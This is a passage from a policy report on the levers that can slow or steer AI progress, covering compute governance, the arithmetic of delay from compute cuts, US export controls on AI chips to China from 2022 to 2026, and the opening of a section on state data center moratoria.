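# Funding, power, regulation and research decisions as levers over AI progress

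## What AI progress depends on, and when a dependence gives someone control

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from huge amounts of text, images and code instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Building one takes money, tens of thousands of specialised chips, a data center to house them, electricity, researchers who know what to try and, in a growing number of places, a government's consent. Each of these depends on people's decisions. An investor can decline to fund the project, a utility can refuse to connect the data center, a ministry can withhold a licence, and a company can tell its own researchers to stop. In recent years governments, local authorities and some AI companies have made such decisions partly to slow AI development, stop some of it, or steer it.

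A model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Training creates the model, and inference is running it afterwards. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Compute gets most of the attention because model performance has followed it so closely. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that training compute for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

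### From money to a released model

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful example of what AI progress depends on, although OpenAI has published little about how it built the model. It depended first on investors, above all Microsoft, who funded OpenAI before it had much to sell. The industry still relies on investors. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) found that private capital funds almost all AI development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI labs' budgets still depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue.

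The money buys or rents chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the American firm Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center graphics processors, and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactured most advanced chips. TSMC depended on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. So Nvidia decides whom to serve first, TSMC decides how much capacity to build, and governments decide which shipments need a licence.

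The chips for a training run of GPT-4's size are generally in one place. Microsoft has a data center in Iowa of the type that trained GPT-4, probably with more than 100 megawatts of capacity, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 sites of that class existed in 2023. Building such a site depends on local decisions. A county or city grants the building permit, and a utility and a grid operator decide when the site gets power. Until then, the project waits in an interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked to join the grid. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

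Once the chips are running, the company's managers decide how to use them. About 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs for the models the public sees. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that never fed directly into a product. Researchers choose those experiments, so AI progress also depends on what they find interesting.

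OpenAI made its own release decisions in 2023. More people now have a say in whether a company releases a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far. For example, the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

People make decisions at every step, but many of those decisions would make no difference to AI as a whole. This report therefore distinguishes between bottlenecks, chokepoints and levers. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage currently limits how fast AI advances. Compute for experiments is a likely example, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats it as the main limit on finding better methods. A lab can rent compute from several cloud companies, though, so a shortage doesn't give any one of them control over the lab. A chokepoint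 is a point in the supply of an input that one or a few actors control and others cannot easily avoid. ASML's position in EUV machines is one of the clearest examples, but ASML earns its money by selling those machines and has no reason of its own to hold AI back. A lever is a chokepoint that someone has both the authority and the will to use for a purpose. The United States has used one since 2022 through export controls that require a government licence to send AI chips to China.

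### Why compute is easier to govern than money, power, permission or ideas

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for a government to look at compute first. It is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and occupies a building the size of several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and two users cannot have the same computing time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, its supply is concentrated in the few firms already named.

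They rate the other ingredients, and the finished model, on the same four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

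These are judgements, not measurements, and several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which Heim and colleagues themselves raise as a possible conflict of interest. The favorable row for compute also needs some qualification, because an owner can put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant. Even when a data center is in plain view, outsiders can't tell which model is training inside it unless the operator reports that.

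Money, electricity, permission and ideas each have some of the four properties. Money is easy to count, and investors can always refuse to hand over their own, but they cannot stop others from investing. Outsiders often learn what the money was for only after the company has spent it. Electricity is in some ways as good a lever as compute, because a substation is hard to hide, a meter gives an exact figure, and a utility can refuse to supply power. But there are many utilities, and a developer refused by one can ask another or generate power on site.

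Within a single country, legal permission is the most concentrated of the things AI progress depends on, because one regulator or minister may have the power to grant it. That power ends at the border, and the regulator knows only what developers report or inspectors find.

Of the things AI progress depends on, ideas are the hardest to control. Anyone can freely copy a paper once it is public, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Freedom of thought and association limits, and should limit, control over the people who have the ideas. But those people can act on their own initiative. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after its employees protested.

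### Six tests for a lever

The four properties affect whether anyone can control an input. Six questions cover whether that control would change AI progress, and for how long.

1. Does the input bind now? Taking away something that a developer has in surplus changes nothing. A lab that has cash and cannot get chips loses little when one more investor stays away.
2. Do few hands hold it? With one supplier, a single decision is enough. With fifty, someone has to organise the other forty-nine.
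3. Can anyone see how developers use it? A rule that nobody can check restrains mainly the people who meant to comply anyway.
4. How fast can developers replace it? EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Where a substitute is close at hand, the likely result is displacement: the restricted activity moves to another place, source or method instead of stopping.
5. Can it select which AI developers build, or can it only change the pace? Refusing electricity to a data center affects a hazardous model and a medical one alike, whereas a regulator who controls release can single out one model. Limits on compute can pick out very large training runs and will miss small specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.
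6. Will its holder keep using it? President Biden's executive order of 2023 told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and his successor revoked the order in January 2025. Bernabei and colleagues had judged that the main obstacle to new rules of this kind was political and not technical, which seems right.

Persistence probably deserves more weight than it gets, and some arithmetic shows why.

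### How much time a cut in compute buys

Developers get more capable models in two ways at once, by using more compute and by using it better. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets them reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain. If it grows by a factor g a year, then after t years it stands at gᵗ times its starting level. Now cut it once, by a factor k, and let growth carry on at the old rate. The developer is back at the old level when gᵗ = k, so:

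delay in years = ln k / ln g

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives physical compute growth of about 5× a year for the most compute-intensive models. The common figure for algorithmic progress is 3× a year. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6× a year. Combined with 5× growth in physical compute, these rates make effective compute grow 15× or 30× a year. The table also includes two extreme rates of algorithmic progress, 1× (none) and 60×.

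| Algorithmic progress per year | Delay from halving compute once | Time to a 100-fold gain, compute growing 5× a year | Time to a 100-fold gain, physical compute frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 5.2 months | 2.9 years | never |
| 3× | 3.1 months | 1.7 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 2.4 months | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 60× | 1.5 months | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |

Destroying half of a developer's compute delays it by about three months. Even a tenfold cut delays it by only ten months at 3× and eight months at 6×. Growth resumes straight away after a cut, so someone who uses a lever once and then relents gains very little. Keeping compute frozen has a larger effect, delaying a hundredfold gain by two and a half years at 3× or a bit over one year at 6×.

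A dollar buys about 1.3× more computing power each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so most of the 5× annual growth in physical compute has to come from larger budgets. If investors held budgets flat, physical compute would grow 1.3× a year and, with algorithms still improving 3× a year, a hundredfold combined gain would take 3.4 years instead of 1.7.

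### How far to trust the numbers

The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain number in the table. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale of capability. They modeled capability as C = k log F + b, where F is training FLOP, k is the return on more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Models in one family share their methods, so b is constant within the family and the slope of C against log F gives k. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and that difference alone changes the estimate from 4× to 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×.

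Other estimates do little to narrow this down. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of roughly 3× to 4×, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the published figures, found error bars from 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author, Anson Ho, who also led the benchmark study, guesses about 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

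The 60× in the table comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025. It measures how fast the training compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone else has reached it. For each score on an index of benchmarks, the paper tracks the smallest amount of training compute anyone had used to match that score. The median decline was 16× a year, and a weighted average gave about 60×. Individual rates ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. A critic commenting on the post took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

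Unlike leaders, followers know that the capability they are pursuing is possible, and they can train a small model on a large one's output. The catch-up rate therefore helps show how long a limit on compute can keep a given capability from a rival, but it is a poor guide to how fast the frontier would move if nobody got new chips. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that efficiency gains erode control over any fixed level of capability, but that as long as scaling still improves models, only the few who can afford the compute will have the most capable ones.

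The 5× figure for physical compute may be less firm than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues report that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, and public estimates do not cover the closed models of 2026, whose developers don't disclose the figures. Epoch AI said in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If training compute now grows only as fast as the world's total AI computing capacity, about 3.3× a year, halving compute would delay progress by 3.6 months at 3× algorithmic progress, which hardly changes the result. It would matter more if the formula were wrong to treat algorithmic progress as independent of the supply of chips.

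Algorithmic progress probably depends on compute too, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments take compute. Whitfill and colleagues model this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ, where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is compute for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments yield, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. In this model, if the growth of all research compute halved, AI progress would eventually slow by half as well, including the part that comes from better algorithms.

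If E stops growing, A keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If A starts out growing 3× a year, the hundredfold gain that took 4.2 years in the table takes about 16 years with β = 0.5 and about 90 years with β = 1. These values of β are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how much the answer for a long freeze depends on an assumption the simple formula leaves out.

Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to a milder case, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, as OpenAI's spending projections imply. AI systems that complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. These dates are uncertain because the forecast assumes that task length doubles every seven months, while Ho and colleagues find a doubling time closer to five months. The proportion between compute growth and progress is a more useful result than the dates.

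Methods may also depend on compute because some bring larger gains in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 by removing improvements from a small model one at a time. The improvements tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. The paper attributes most of the rest to two changes that help more in larger runs: the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain the paper could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

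Cunningham and colleagues write the extreme version as C = min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further ideas add nothing until someone builds more chips. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the experiments used tiny models and, as Epoch AI points out, the conclusions extrapolate across five orders of magnitude of compute. Recent gains without much growth in training compute also count against the extreme version, and Epoch AI thinks better training data is a more natural explanation for them.

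The table could also overstate how much a freeze on chips would delay progress, if AI systems take over enough of the research to speed it up. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or staff if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by 15%. They put the recent figure at about 9%, using a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think overstates the benefit, and expect the figure to rise. But AI systems that do research need chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A lab that loses half its compute can still finish its next model on schedule by cutting back on experiments, because the final training run takes so little of the total. The delay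 would then show up in later models.

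## US export controls on AI chips for China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and until January 2026 it denied applications by default. Its aim was to stay ahead of China rather than to slow AI everywhere. While chips are scarce, Nvidia sells the chips it can't sell in China to buyers elsewhere, so the controls move computing power between countries and probably have little effect on the world's total. They are still the only long trial of limiting a whole country's compute, and the best evidence available on whether a government can hold developers back by withholding a single input.

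### Why chips are the narrowest point

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, TSMC their manufacture, and ASML the lithography machines used to make them. Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, even when the total includes chips designed by Google and Amazon, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual survey. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it.

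Most of these companies are not American, but US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia can therefore need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

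Chip design has been the easiest part of the supply chain for China to replace. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Huawei launched its Ascend AI chips in 2018, four years before the controls. Making them in quantity is much harder. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

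### Four years of rules

The October 2022 rules covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept roughly the arithmetic speed of its A100 and H100 but were legal to sell to China because their links were slower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS extended the rules to cover them. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

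In October 2023 BIS tightened its limit on chips' arithmetic speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but high memory bandwidth. Running a model (inference) depends heavily on memory bandwidth, while training depends more on arithmetic. Chinese customers bought around 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Together these have only as much arithmetic power as 224,000 H100s, but ChinaTalk considers a single H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. So for a year and a half the controls limited Chinese companies much more in training models than in running them.

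The 2023 rules applied to companies as well as places, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence just as its parent in Shenzhen did. But they did not expressly cover Chinese firms that rented time on chips others owned, an omission that later became very important.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have added a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. It would also have covered the trained parameters of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, an early attempt to apply export-control law to a model itself. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

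Dropping the Diffusion Rule, which had reinforced earlier guidance, left companies unsure whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still held. After a year of uncertainty, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese-owned companies received abroad during that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that the guidance let data centers keep using those chips.

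Meanwhile President Trump had relaxed the controls on China itself. According to the law firm Pillsbury, he announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications.

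BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 performs almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of just under 16,000. The January rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the first limit, since one B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100. Sellers also had to meet several conditions:

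- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
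- The applicant must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The testing condition brings the chips onto American soil, where the government can charge a 25% tariff before they go on to China.

These conditions gave the US government far more information than a flat refusal would have. But once a chip is in a Chinese data center, BIS has to rely largely on what the buyer says about who uses it.

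### What Washington licensed and Beijing kept out

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the Commerce Department's licensing figures on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the department approved 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Báo Quảng Ninh, a Vietnamese newspaper, puts the exact number at 879,868, across 21 applications. Tencent received permission for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

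In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told the committee that shipments of the chips had begun but were very few. Buyers needed an import licence from Beijing as well as the American licence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

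By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stockpile was equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. That is more than the roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips that ChinaTalk estimates China had legally bought from abroad since 2020.

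The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China for all its licensed Hopper data center chips, including the H200. If those sales had covered the Hong Kong stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, a server with eight of these chips sold for about $300,000 in mainland China. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the chips as sales, or the anonymous sources' number is too high.

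Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, three times the price a year before. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the US permits, worth over $35 billion at list price. The Chinese government overrode them because it did not want to depend more on American technology. The Information reported in July, according to CNA, that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, which would be used for training, and that Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

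So China, as the importing state, also held a lever. Its import controls affected the same companies as Washington's export controls, and for the H200 in autumn 2026 they were probably stricter. Unlike Washington, Beijing was reserving a market for Chinese chipmakers, and it could release the stockpile whenever it judged that its AI companies' need for the chips outweighed protecting that market.

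Nvidia then withdrew as well. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he saw no need for tighter limits on older Nvidia chips, which suggests the halt was the company's own choice. The China sales it gave up were about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, which Financial Express (2026) puts at $115.8 billion.

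Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had resigned as chief executive the week before. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported that he left after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed International. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in violation of the controls. The former Megaspeed executive is under investigation in the US, and Beijing has denied trying to spy on Huang. These are allegations, but they drew attention to Megaspeed's ordinary business of selling Chinese companies computing time on chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

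### Renting what China could not buy

A Chinese AI company can train a model on chips it rents in another country. After the US tightened its controls in 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to new data centers that sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, since the customer received no goods, software or technology.

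On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to stop this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November and the public could comment afterwards. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if the seller knows that the center will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

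"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP. An H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 chips, a figure The Vanguard USA (2026) also gives. The chips in such a small cluster would draw about one megawatt. In a year of training at 40% of peak speed, they would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's extra duties for developers begin. A Chinese lab could still rent enough chips without a licence to test ideas and train modest models, but not enough to train a frontier model in a useful amount of time.

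Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked" data centers that share resources and balance their workloads, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between them. If a data center fills up with Chinese customers after the chips arrive, its owner then needs a licence. Centers that already served such customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face future export restrictions. Recommender systems, such as those that choose posts or products for an online service's users, are exempt.

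The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the United Arab Emirates also faces a new licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule but keeps its worldwide reach through an end-use control with a narrower target.

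It is uncertain how long the remote access rule will stand. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought existing law did not let it regulate rented compute. BIS now also claims that supplying compute to Chinese companies from third countries has been illegal since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier advice. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". The government was also divided. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its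 own regulation.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported. The size of the setback depends on how much computing power Chinese companies rent, and estimates of that are poor. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access will provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk estimates that the share is already above a third. It asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute served companies from China, and none of them would say.

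### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk counted China's chips by the route through which Chinese companies got them. It converted every type to H100-equivalents by comparing peak arithmetic speed.

| Route | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
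| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of Chinese models reached nearly the same number. The two estimates were compared only at the end, so their agreement is reassuring, but the figures for smuggling and remote access come from simulations that involve a lot of guesswork. News of a single smuggling case raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

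One rough check comes from a Chinese official's speech, which a reader of the article pointed out. The official put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the official meant 16-bit operations, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with a total of 1.8 million across ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China.

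China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what is counted, but the United States has several times as much on every count here. Not counting smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Five American companies owned 71%. Epoch AI also finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million chips for China, which includes smuggled and rented ones, would be about 14% of a world total of 20 million.

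### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. TIME, citing Epoch AI, reported that Chinese language models had trailed American ones by seven months on average. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models in general are about four months behind the best closed ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that they are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The open-weight figures are relevant to China because most Chinese labs publish their models' weights (Luong, 2026, *Two Loops*).

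The formula in the first section predicts a lag of roughly this length. If the United States has 7.2 times China's compute (72% against 10%) and effective compute grows 15× a year, China should trail by ln 7.2 / ln 15 years, or nearly nine months. At 30× a year, the lag would be seven months. The close match with TIME's figure is partly luck. National totals are a crude measure of the compute behind any one model, because American companies divide theirs among several labs and hundreds of millions of users. But the calculation shows that a sevenfold disadvantage in chips is compatible with a lag of well under a year, so critics who take the short lag as proof that the controls failed are expecting too much of them.

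The licence applications give one way to estimate what the gap would have been without controls. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked to ship would have slightly more than doubled China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents. On the same formula, a one-time increase of that size equals about three months of progress, which is a large part of the present lag. Beijing's refusal to admit the 600,000 H200s set its own labs back by a little less than a month. These numbers are rough, since companies may have applied for more chips than they expected to get, and they leave out whatever Chinese firms would have bought between 2022 and 2025. With free access to chips throughout that period, China might well have caught up or come close.

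Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is one of several things that make any such estimate less certain. A Chinese lab that distills an American model gets some of the benefit of American compute without obtaining any chips, and chip controls don't prevent this. The observed lag is therefore shorter than the difference in chips alone would produce.

Smuggling and rented compute also mean that nobody has observed what tight controls would do. On ChinaTalk's numbers, China got just over half of its compute through one of these two routes. Some of its best models may depend on them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. The Indian Express described a study that found numerical patterns typical of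 Blackwell hardware in the published weights of Chinese models. Even if the study is right, the patterns don't show where the chips were. A lab could have rented them in Malaysia, which many lawyers thought was legal at the time.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips abroad for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that the delay wouldn't prevent training, which seems right. The heavy data traffic in training is between chips in the same building, and researchers in Beijing only need to send instructions. The reader thought China's own restrictions on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle.

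If the November rule took away all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, the formula would give a delay of about two months. That may be too low for the leading labs, which probably rent newer chips than they can buy. The two-month figure is also based on a one-time loss of compute. The Institute for Progress expects rented compute to grow faster than the rest of China's supply, so a rule that stayed in force for years would set China back more than a calculation from the current amount of rented compute would indicate.

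### Preserving a lead or building a rival

In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), two Republican committee chairmen credited the controls with strengthening America's advantage. They said China gets around the controls through smuggling, distillation and remote access, which on this view are reasons to tighten the rules further. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that one of the two, Brian Mast, had warned in January that China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell there freely.

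Huang argued for years that if American companies can't sell to China, Chinese customers will pay Chinese chipmakers to improve until those customers no longer need Nvidia, and American companies will lose both revenue and influence. Kessler defended the January licences on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan linked the shortage of compute to China's emphasis on efficient models and described an aggressive drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency. James concluded in August 2026 that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already cornered the market.

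The timing gives this argument some support. Ascend chips existed before the controls but spread mainly from 2024, after the second round had blocked exports of the H800 to China. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target of 2027.

Beijing's handling of the H200 counts against the idea that sales would have kept China dependent on American chips. Washington offered the chips and Chinese companies wanted them badly, but Beijing kept most of them out to protect its own chip industry. It had wanted that industry before 2022 and would presumably still want it if the US lifted all its controls. The controls probably made this policy easier for China to pursue, since companies that couldn't get Nvidia's best chips gave up less by buying Huawei's.

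The main disagreement is about what limits Huawei. If it lacked customers, every chip Nvidia could not sell would help it grow. Epoch AI's work suggests that it lacks memory and manufacturing capacity, because US controls restrict its most important ways of scaling up. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A company this short of supply can't turn extra orders into many more chips for some years. Other large Chinese companies still rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, for most of their training, which further slows the switch to Huawei's chips.

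This makes the controls on memory and chipmaking machines more important than those on finished chips. Limits on finished chips deprive Chinese labs of compute now, but they also create a market for Huawei that it could fill if not for the limits on memory and machines. If Washington relaxed the limits on memory and machines but kept those on finished chips, it would get the outcome Huang warned about. The lead that the controls protect therefore depends on how long Chinese firms need to make their own high-bandwidth memory and a substitute for EUV lithography, and nobody outside those firms has a good estimate.

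## The Texas freeze and the New York moratorium on data centers, 2026

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where export controls don't apply and developers can buy any chips Nvidia will sell them. Developers still need buildings and electricity, and state officials have to approve parts of both. In 2026 the governors of Texas and New York withheld some of those approvals. The Texas case matters more because Texas is the country's largest market for new data centers.

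### Where an official can refuse

A data center developer in Texas first asks the local utility for a connection. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit that runs most of the state's grid, has to study the request if the data center will draw at least 75 megawatts, enough for nearly 19,000 homes. Electricity spreads along every connected path, so ERCOT needs to know how a new load would affect lines far from the site and which of them would need upgrades.

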